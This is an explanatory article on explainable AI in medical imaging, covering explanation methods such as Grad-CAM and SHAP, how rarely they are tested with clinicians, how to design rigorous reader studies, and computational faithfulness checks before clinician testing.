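# Testing explainable AI with clinicians: why few methods are tested and how to run a rigorous study

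## Explanation methods in medical AI and what counts as a clinical user study

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops techniques for showing why an AI model gave a particular output, or how the model works in general. In medicine, the models are mostly neural networks that read scans, pathology slides or patient records, and they often return only a number, such as a probability of disease, a measurement or a risk score. Nobody can tell from a network's millions of weights why it produced that number. Researchers have proposed explanation methods because they expect clinicians who see the grounds for a prediction to know better when to follow it. Finding out whether clinicians decide better with an explanation than with the prediction alone requires an experiment with clinicians.

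### One X-ray, several explanations

Take an invented patient with a cough and a fever. A model reads the chest X-ray and returns a pneumonia probability of 0.82.

The usual addition is a heatmap (or saliency map), a colour overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output. Here it might be red over the lower right lung. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that is now very common in medical imaging. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how steeply the pneumonia score changes with each value in a grid, then averages those slopes to give the grid a single weight. It adds the grids together in proportion to their weights, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray.

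In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was a coarse 14 by 14, so on a film 35 centimetres wide each cell covers about two and a half centimetres. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes another limit, which is that a heatmap shows where the model was sensitive but not what it detected there. Red over the lower right lung could equally indicate pneumonia, a collapsed segment or a stray electrode.

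Feature scores instead assign a number to each input. Suppose the model also uses the patient's age and temperature. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. Since that change depends on which inputs have already been added, SHAP averages it over every possible order. The averages add up exactly to the difference between the model's typical output and its output for this patient. If the typical output is 0.20, the scores might be +0.45 for the shadow in the right lung, +0.12 for temperature and +0.05 for age, giving an output of 0.82.

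LIME, an older method, produces similar scores more crudely. On an image, it blanks out random sets of patches, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the versions closest to the original counting most. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning additive scores meets three conditions they set, including that the scores sum to the output, and that LIME with its usual settings breaks at least one of them. The proof concerns only how the scores are divided among the inputs. A score of +0.12 for temperature describes the model and does not establish that the fever is medically informative.

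Other methods explain a prediction with whole images instead of pixels and scores. A model might show the clinician three earlier X-rays from patients with confirmed pneumonia that resemble the current one, or match a patch of the current X-ray to a stored patch from its training images, known as a prototype. Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype model on fetal ultrasound and compare its logic to that of a clinician who thinks, "This looks like a 30-week fetus I have seen before." A counterfactual explanation is a copy of the patient's own X-ray, altered just enough that the model would no longer predict pneumonia. For example, a cloudy patch might be removed. Another AI model has to generate the altered X-ray, and Nicolson and colleagues note that such models offer limited guarantees that the image will be clinically meaningful.

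Concept-based explanations use the vocabulary of the specialty. In one design, the network first scores named findings (consolidation present, pleural effusion absent) and then computes the diagnosis from those scores. The findings resemble a radiologist's report, but people usually have to choose the concepts and label them by hand in the training images.

Models that handle both images and language can also write out their reasoning. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model trained to interpret X-rays step by step as a radiologist would, including doubts and alternative diagnoses. In its reader study, radiologists who saw the full reasoning were more confident and finished reports sooner. *CheXthought* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked several such models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step without giving them one. Every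 model described findings every time. A fluent explanation is therefore not evidence that the model used the image, although the experiment does not prove that models ignore an image when they have one.

### Built in or added on, faithful or plausible

Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME are post hoc methods, which developers apply to a model that already exists. Prototype networks and networks that compute the diagnosis from named findings are intrinsically interpretable, which *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* defines as having a structure that makes the model itself understandable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that built-in explanations are not necessarily true, and that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their cautionary example is attention weights, the numbers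 that govern how much a language model draws on each word. Researchers thought these weights showed the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on it. Written reasoning fits neither category well, because the model produces it on the way to an answer that may not depend on it. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) criticises earlier medical work for improving the reasoning text without testing whether it affects the answer.

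Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to explicitly distinguish faithfulness from plausibility every time they evaluate an explanation. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person.

How plausible a heatmap looks to a radiologist can differ greatly from how faithful it is to the model. Suppose hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so films labeled "portable" show pneumonia more often, and suppose the model's 0.82 depends mostly on that label. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner of the film, which a radiologist would find absurd, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the lung would look excellent. The faithful heatmap is more useful because it reveals that the model will fail in a hospital with different labels.

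Clinicians therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that better decisions do not prove faithfulness, using a hypothetical system whose heatmap over a text marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly do better with this system because they would learn that marked punctuation indicates a wrong prediction, even though no heatmap reflects anything the model did. This case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will produce some of the same benefit.

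A user study and a faithfulness test measure different things, so a good result on one cannot replace the other. Researchers run faithfulness tests on the model, without clinicians. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary from task to task. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

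### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and most later work uses their scheme. In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, without involving people. This takes few resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, add that automated measures are not guaranteed to reflect what people prefer.

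Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, often lay people, on a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two image networks that had given the same correct answer, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 points with the sharpened version of Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with an older method, so the heatmaps evidently carried some information about model quality. The images were everyday photographs, however, so the result offers little guidance for clinical decisions such as whether to start antibiotics.

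In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors performing diagnoses, and they allow a shortened version of the task when experts' time is scarce.

### A ladder of study designs

Involving doctors is not enough to reach that last level. Medical papers use the term "clinical evaluation" for very different exercises, so it helps to rank them by what each can show.

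In the least rigorous studies, one doctor or a handful look at some images and give an opinion. *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a chest X-ray model, includes a clinician review of 100 heatmaps, with a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from films that the model had classified correctly, so the review does not cover heatmaps for wrong predictions, where clinicians most need help. Such a review can catch a grossly broken method (in this one, 9% of the heatmaps showed attention to image artefacts), but otherwise it measures only plausibility.

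A rating survey systematically collects opinions from more clinicians. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, sent clinicians an online questionnaire with Grad-CAM and LIME images, some of them from pneumonia X-rays, and got 26 responses, eight from radiologists. Respondents rated Grad-CAM higher than LIME on coherence and trust, with some doubts about its clinical usability. Sixteen of the 26 had never used an AI imaging tool. Surveys like this are useful early in design because they can show which format clinicians like and what confuses them. But respondents did not use the explanations to diagnose patients, so the survey cannot show that any diagnosis would have changed.

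In a clinician user study in the strict sense, health professionals use an explanation on a clinical task and researchers measure their decisions or judgements. This is often a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same set of cases under defined conditions. If every reading includes the explanation, the study can show that clinicians are able to work with the tool and roughly how well, but it has no baseline against which to compare their accuracy.

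A simple before-and-after comparison is only a little better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM and then with it, and accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. A second look at a scan can raise accuracy by itself. A heatmap over a nodule also reveals that the model found something there, so it works partly as a prediction. The gain of 3.2 percentage points therefore can't be divided among the second look, the prediction and the explanation.

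In a randomised reader study, chance decides which clinicians see the explanation, or in which order each clinician meets the conditions. A randomised vignette study does the same with written descriptions of patients. Randomisation allows these studies to show that the explanation caused a change in decisions, at least for the clinicians and cases tested. They cannot show whether the same change would occur in practice, such as during a busy night shift.

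That requires a trial in live care, where clinicians treat actual patients with and without the explanation and the outcomes can include what happens to the patients. The comparison matters as much as the setting. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rank studies on a similar scale by closeness to practice, and their top level includes any prospective deployment. They place a fetal ultrasound study by Bashir and colleagues there, with 46 clinicians in six hospitals, and report that the clinicians judged the explanations useful. The setting is very close to practice, but a survey could have collected that outcome.

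### The arms and the incremental effect

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs clinicians to work under at least two conditions, and preferably three. In the unaided arm, they decide without AI. In the prediction-only arm, they see the model's output, such as 0.82. In the explanation arm, they see the same output with the explanation being tested, such as a heatmap or similar cases. The explanation's incremental effect is the difference in outcome between the explanation arm and the prediction-only arm. The same clinicians can take part in all three arms.

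Nicolson and colleagues ran this comparison with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, who estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each stage.

| Arm | What the clinician saw | Mean error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | The ultrasound image | 23.5 days |
| Prediction-only | The image and the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Explanation | The image, the same estimate and the prototype explanation | 14.3 days |

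Clinicians' error fell by 9.2 days in total, and 7.8 of those days came when they saw the prediction alone. Error fell by a further 1.4 days when explanations were added, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). With ten participants, that result is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the last improvement, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations even though the average error fell. The study is informative because it included a prediction-only stage. Without it, Nicolson and colleagues could have accurately reported that explainable AI cut clinicians' error by 39%.

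Some studies omit the condition in which clinicians see the model's predictions without explanations. In *Computer-aided diagnosis of chest X-ray for COVID-19 diagnosis in external validation study*, eight radiologists read 180 chest X-rays in two sessions, once with the films alone and once with the model's probabilities, with Grad-CAM heatmaps available if they were unsure about the probabilities. The researchers randomised the order of the sessions and kept the task realistic. This design can show whether the probabilities and heatmaps together help radiologists, but it can't separate the benefit of the heatmaps from that of the probabilities.

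## How few methods are tested with clinicians, and why

Few studies isolate the effect of an explanation as Nicolson and colleagues did, and researchers never test most explanation methods with clinicians. Estimates of how often researchers validate their explanations range from under 1% of papers to about half. The estimates differ because reviewers counted different papers and had different standards for what qualified as a test.

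### The counts and their denominators

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) ran the widest search, reported in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI across all fields. They then narrowed these to the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and scored them by hand. Sixteen were off topic, 109 included no test with people, and 128 included one, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

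That percentage is a minimum, because Suh and colleagues did not score the other 18,001 papers. Their narrower search looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial" or "feedback", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only radiologists reading X-rays. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Some error is likely, because Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Dividing 607 by 18,254 gives roughly 3%, though the two teams collected their papers separately.

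The share is higher at the leading machine-learning conferences. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three of these conferences. Its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 spot checks. By this method, 11% of the papers included a user study. The users in any of these counts could be students or online workers, so the share of papers with clinicians is lower.

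*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) covers 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to cancer scans. Of these, 193 reported some validation of the explanation and 178 reported none.

| Review | Papers counted | What counted as a test | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 explainable AI papers, all fields | A study with people, if the title or abstract pointed to one | 0.7% |
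| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers at machine-learning conferences | Any user study | 11% |
| Fotopoulos | 371 cancer-imaging studies | Any check of the explanation, with or without people | 52% |
| Fotopoulos | The same 371 studies | Mainly feedback from experts or users | 28% |

"Under 1%" and "about half" are therefore compatible. If a team compared its heatmaps with tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn years earlier for another purpose, Suh and colleagues would score the paper as having no human evaluation, while Fotopoulos could count it as validated. The two counts also cover different fields. A cancer-imaging team probably has a radiologist among its collaborators, but the inventors of a general-purpose method often don't.

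The 52% also overstates how many studies validated their explanations rigorously, since most of those 193 studies belong on the lower rungs of the ladder of study designs. Of the 193, 104 relied mainly on expert or user feedback, and another 74 combined methods, usually including feedback. Fotopoulos found that the experts typically judged only whether an explanation was plausible. Ten studies relied on numerical metrics, but most of those metrics measured the accuracy of the model's predictions, not the quality of its explanations. Very few teams used the results to change the model.

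Even when explanation methods are tested with users, the studies are often weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the 607 papers they reviewed lacked a comparison with a baseline or with a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the model's reasons. Most also involved people and settings far from actual use. Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers they reviewed. Many teams had recruited college students, even for tools meant for doctors or pilots. Many only asked participants whether the output was explainable, yes or no, or compared the new method with one that had obvious errors.

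### Fifty-one imaging studies

The most relevant count comes from Ud Din and colleagues, who searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Although their search required terms for physicians or radiologists and for surveys or questionnaires, they rejected 90 of the papers they read in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanation. They kept 51 studies, 23 of them from 2025.

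These studies are small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and 33 of the 51 had 10 or fewer. The largest had 118 participants. Ud Din and colleagues call it the most rigorous of the set because its researchers randomised participants between three explanation methods and calculated the sample size in advance, but also note that the participants were not experts. Thirty-seven studies tested heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input, and 20 of them used Grad-CAM. Eleven studies tested explanations by example and six tested concept-based ones.

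Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies (60%) at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. (These figures add up to 52, so there is a small error somewhere.) They scored each study on five criteria suited to its design, then adjusted the rating for the number of clinicians. A study with fewer than 10 clinicians was rated high risk whatever its score, and one with 10 to 19 was rated moderate risk at best.

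They describe these thresholds as somewhat arbitrary, and the adjustment mixes the imprecision of a small sample with bias, which pushes a result in one direction. Under this rule, a carefully randomised experiment with nine radiologists falls in the same group as one doctor's opinion of some heatmaps, while a questionnaire with 97 clinicians and no comparison condition counts as low risk. The 60% figure fairly summarises how small and loosely designed the studies are, but it does not mean that 60% of them got the wrong answer.

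Ud Din and colleagues describe only two of the eight studies rated low-risk as measuring the incremental effect, by comparing clinicians' accuracy with the prediction alone and with an explanation added. One found no significant gain, and in the other, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Of all 51 studies, 21 collected clinicians' opinions of the output without measuring whether it changed any decision.

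### Good results for trust, mixed results for safety

Ud Din and colleagues also sorted the findings by direction, using only studies that had measured the outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
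| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference between methods | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Only six studies tested it explicitly, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Explanations that researchers had designed to counter uncritical acceptance did better than ordinary ones. Both studies with positive results used such explanations, and one of them presented evidence for and against the diagnosis.

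The good results for trust and the poor ones for safety may have the same cause. If an explanation makes every prediction more convincing, clinicians will report more trust, and they will also follow the AI more often when it is wrong. Six studies cannot establish this. Even if they were a random sample, two positive results out of six would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 78%. But the results for understanding and trust can't replace the missing safety studies.

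The positive rows also need caution, because counting studies by direction gives a study with four doctors the same weight as one with 97, and a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. It also leaves out what each study compared. For example, among the positive results for decisions, Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and explanations. The same surgeons had reached 87.7% with the prediction alone, so the explanation added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. That study should not count as positive evidence for explanations themselves. Counting by direction can also hide benefits, since a study with ten clinicians will often miss a modest but real one and be recorded as "no effect".

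Publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones, distorts such tallies further. Suppose 60 small teams test explanations that make no difference. By chance, clinicians will do slightly better with the explanation in about 30 of the studies and slightly worse in the other 30. If all 30 teams with favourable results publish but only 10 of the others do, 75% of the published studies will favour the explanation, which is about the share in the table for understanding and for trust. How much publication bias affected the 51 studies is unknown, and Ud Din and colleagues judged them too different to combine statistically.

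A meta-analysis, which pools the size of the effects, avoids some of these problems. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles across many fields. Among the 7,706 participants in the comparison of AI support with and without explanations, the average gain from explanations was small, though its exact size may not carry over to clinicians. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, which is a reason to expect that the imaging literature, with so few low-risk studies, overstates the benefit. Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues saw the most consistently positive results for explanations by example, but they compared studies that used different tasks, so the advantage is a hypothesis to test.

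*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends beyond imaging to clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians about individual patients. It covers 31 evaluations with people, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Its summary lists clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20, neutral in 11 and negative in none. The survey includes only papers from highly ranked conferences and journals, which may have excluded some disappointing results.

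A tally of clinicians' perceptions can also make explanations look better than they are, because it misses some kinds of harm. In a neurology study, one of the "neutral" entries, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. Gambetti and colleagues also report that explanations often increased clinicians' mental workload while improving their trust.

### Why researchers skip the study

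The reviews counted papers but did not collect the authors' reasons for not testing their methods with people. Some of the reasons below are therefore better documented than others.

The best-documented reason is that many authors think a test is unnecessary. Suh and colleagues found papers in which authors argued that a method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others relied on having trained the model with data from people, or assumed an explanation was clear because it was short or in plain language. Suh and colleagues reply that short texts in a reader's own language can still be confusing, and that domain experts can be badly overconfident about how well they understand methods they helped create.

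Automatic metrics are an easier alternative to user studies, and researchers use them more often. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues sampled, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and found that 35% had evaluated the methods with quantitative metrics and 12% with user studies. The reason for this preference is less well documented. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they cost more and take longer, but they call this explanation anecdotal.

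The demand on clinicians' time is a plausible reason why few methods are tested with them. If 20 radiologists each read 60 cases in three arms, at two minutes a reading, a study would take 120 hours of their time, before any training or repeat sessions. A computer can calculate a faithfulness score for the same 60 cases without using any of that time. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes user studies on real-world tasks as important but hard and time-consuming, and Gambetti and colleagues warn that testing with real experts can be costly. The median of 10 clinicians in the imaging studies is consistent with limited clinician time, although small samples could also reflect low ambition.

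Publishing incentives also discourage testing with clinicians. Of the 617 conference papers, 77% proposed a new method. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a culture in computer science that discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, because such papers contain no novel method, and discourages them most when the methods fail. If that is right, the same incentive prevents studies from being run and disappointing results from being published. Both Pičulin and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to give more credit for evaluation. These are the views of people inside the field. A comparison of acceptance rates for papers with and without user studies would be stronger evidence, but none of these works provides one.

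Many methods are also published without a stated use. Only 11% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. In cancer imaging, Fotopoulos found that early studies often gave aims such as "to improve interpretability" without naming a clinical application or a user, though more recent ones are increasingly specific. It is fairly safe to infer that this vagueness makes testing harder, because anyone testing a heatmap released "to improve interpretability" has to decide for themselves which clinicians it is for, which decision it should support and how to measure success.

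The evidence on expertise is more indirect. Ud Din and colleagues observe that developers often bring clinicians in only after designing and building the explanation. Only 12 of the 51 imaging studies appeared in journals written mainly for practising clinicians. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier check of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Four of those papers referred to relevant social science, and none tested anything with people. Many teams probably lack anyone who knows how to run an experiment on human decisions, but this is an inference because these reviews did not tabulate the authors' professions.

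Ethics approval is another plausible cause, though there is little direct evidence for it. Moshkovitz and colleagues went through a Harvard review board for a questionnaire with 34 respondents, and a study using patients' scans in several hospitals will usually involve more paperwork. It is unclear whether the approval process deters teams or only delays them.

Models also go out of date. A team might spend a year recruiting clinicians and running sessions, then find that developers have replaced the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the related argument that explainability research must move as fast as the models do. They answer that clear goals and evaluations would also serve future methods. This answer applies more to a study's design than to its results. A finding about how radiologists respond to heatmaps could still hold for the next model, but only if that model makes similar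 mistakes.

Researchers also object that people are biased and that representative participants are hard to find. Suh and colleagues reply that the datasets used to measure accuracy have the same problems and also took a long time to collect, yet everyone uses them. This is a good answer to the complaint that human studies are imperfect, but a weaker one to concerns about cost, because thousands of teams can reuse a dataset, while each new explanation method needs its own study with clinicians.

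### Work that does not need clinicians

Some explainability research has a sound reason for not testing with clinicians. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods whose inventors claim they are useful to stakeholders, but explicitly exempt research that studies model internals to understand neural networks scientifically. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for explanations that serve scientific discovery. If a model leads researchers to a biological principle, specialists can check the principle directly.

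Suh and colleagues expect such cases to be a small minority. That may be an underestimate for machine-learning conferences, where Moshkovitz and colleagues classed 19% of the papers as mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. But excluding those papers would raise the share with a user study only from 11% to about 14%, even if none of the excluded papers had one.

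Clinicians are also the wrong people to test explanations meant for debugging, because developers are the ones who use them. For example, a developer who sees in a heatmap that the pneumonia model relied on the "portable" label on the X-ray can retrain the model without the label, and no clinician has to see the heatmap. The developer needs to know that the heatmap is faithful and that it exposes faults that ordinary testing would miss. About half of the practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave debugging as a goal.

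Whether a method needs a clinician study depends on the claim made about it. Grad-CAM does not need one as a developer's tool, but it does once someone puts it on a radiologist's screen and claims that it will improve diagnosis. Whoever does this, often a hospital or company rather than the method's inventors, is responsible for providing the evidence.

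## What to check before recruiting clinicians

Before a team shows a heatmap to radiologists, it should find out whether the heatmap reflects the model at all. A computer can check much of this in hours or days, so it makes sense to run these checks before recruiting clinicians. If a method fails, the team should find out why before testing it with clinicians. Even if it passes, a user study may still find that it has no benefit.

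Many teams don't check their explanations. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed 187 papers that applied an explanation method to a practical problem and called the resulting model explainable. Of these, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations at all. Some teams may not know how. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

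### Deleting what the heatmap marks

If a heatmap is faithful, hiding the regions it marks as important should change the model's output more than hiding other regions. *RISE* (2018) turned this idea into two scores. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, usually to a blurred copy of the image. Each score is the area under the curve that plots the model's output against the fraction of pixels removed or added. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

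Take the invented patient whose X-ray gave a pneumonia probability of 0.82.

| Share of pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output, deleting in heatmap order | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Output, deleting in random order | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

This heatmap passes because deleting in its order lowers the output much faster than deleting in random order. In the insertion test, outputs of 0.10, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.82 would give an area of 0.65, again better than the 0.49 for random order. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) takes a deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the network no longer recognizes the bird at all. This rule of thumb would be exact only if the output stayed at 1 until that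 point and then dropped straight to zero.

A method's score matters less than how it compares with the score for a random order. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports an insertion-type test on chest X-rays in which a random mask scored 0.683. Guided integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes of the output along a path from a baseline image to the real one, scored higher, at 0.735. Grad-CAM scored only 0.594, so restoring the regions it marked recovered the prediction less well than restoring regions at random. Yet Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than most, and the paper advises caution with the metric. Grad-CAM may have been unfaithful to that network, or the test may favour scattered pixels over one compact patch because they give the network a rough version of the whole film.

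A deeper problem with deletion is that an X-ray with parts deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing part mattered. ROAR (remove and retrain) gets around this by deleting the top-ranked pixels from the training images as well and training a new model on them. If the new model is much less accurate, those pixels carried useful information. But this tests a different model from the one the radiologist will use.

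*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still recommends checking RISE heatmaps with either deletion and insertion or ROAR, and comparing RISE with other methods. Deletion and insertion somewhat favor RISE, because it also builds its heatmaps by hiding regions, in thousands of random sets, and recording how the output changes.

A pass means the marked regions affect this model's output more than other regions do. A method that does no better than random order should not go on to testing with clinicians, unless the team can show that the way it hid the pixels caused the failure, for example by repeating the test with the pixels blurred instead of blacked out.

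### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model has to depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so its heatmaps should change.

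Suppose a trained model multiplies temperature by a weight of 0.9 and age by a weight of 0.1, then adds the results. A gradient explanation reports how steeply the output changes with each input, so for this model it is the pair of weights. If scrambling changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.7, the explanation changes with them, and the method passes. A method that still ranked temperature far ahead of age would fail, because its explanation would not reflect the new weights.

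On image networks, heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed with the network's weights, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same heatmap whatever the weights were. Its heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and needs no training. On a chest X-ray, such a filter would trace the ribs, heart and lungs, and a busy reader could easily mistake the result for an explanation.

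The same researchers also trained a network on randomly assigned labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. These labels had no real connection to the images, so there was none for a heatmap to explain. A heatmap that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't be showing how the image relates to the diagnosis.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied weight scrambling to chest X-ray networks for pneumonia and for pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. It tested eight heatmap methods, comparing heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. To pass, a method's heatmaps of one film before and after scrambling had to be less similar than heatmaps of two different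 films typically are. For example, if heatmaps of different films typically have a similarity of 0.40, the similarity before and after scrambling has to be below 0.40. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia.

Guided backpropagation passed on both, and plain gradients failed on pneumothorax, the reverse of the 2018 result. This may be because the outcome depends on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues. In that paper, guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. For example, integrated gradients fails when researchers drop the plus and minus signs from its scores and passes when they keep them.

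A team should run this test on its own model and images instead of citing someone else's result. A failure is a strong warning, and the team should explain it before the clinician study goes ahead. Passing is only weak evidence that a heatmap is accurate, because the heatmap can change with the model's weights and still describe them poorly.

### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

In medical imaging, researchers often compare the heatmap with an expert's outline of the disease. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both shapes divided by the area inside either. If a radiologist outlines 40 square centimetres of lung, the heatmap marks 60, and the two areas overlap by 20, the score is 20 / (40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25. Hit rate, a more lenient score, is how often the heatmap's hottest point falls inside the outline.

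Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They applied seven heatmap methods to networks that recognise ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own, which were compared with the reference to give a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower.

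The averages combine very different results. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% below the radiologists' for lung lesions but higher than theirs for consolidation. Results were worst for small and irregular shapes, as expected with a 14 by 14 grid stretched over a whole film. The network recognised support devices very well, ranking a film with a device above one without it about 97% of the time, but the heatmap's hottest point landed on the device in only 36% of cases. Even the radiologists' best average overlap with the reference was 0.72, for an enlarged heart, so a heatmap should not have to reach 1.

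Saporta and colleagues calculated these scores only on films where the finding was present and the network had found it. That was a fair way to test the heatmaps, but it leaves out false alarms. An overlap score can't easily cover those, because a film without the finding has no outline to compare the heatmap with.

Arun and colleagues added a comparison that every such test should have. They averaged all the disease outlines in their training and validation data into one picture and used it as the heatmap for every patient. On pneumonia, this picture scored 0.465 on a scale where 1 means marking every diseased pixel and no others. It beat seven of the eight heatmap methods. The exception was XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image and scored 0.519. A network trained to draw boxes around pneumonia scored 0.596.

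| Heatmap method | Changes when weights are scrambled: pneumothorax | Changes when weights are scrambled: pneumonia | Locates disease better than the fixed picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, smoothed integrated gradients | No | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | No | No | No |
| XRAI | No | No | Yes |

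No method passed both tests on either disease. The method that located disease best was one of the two that failed the scrambling test every time. A heatmap can evidently highlight the right area without depending much on what the network learned.

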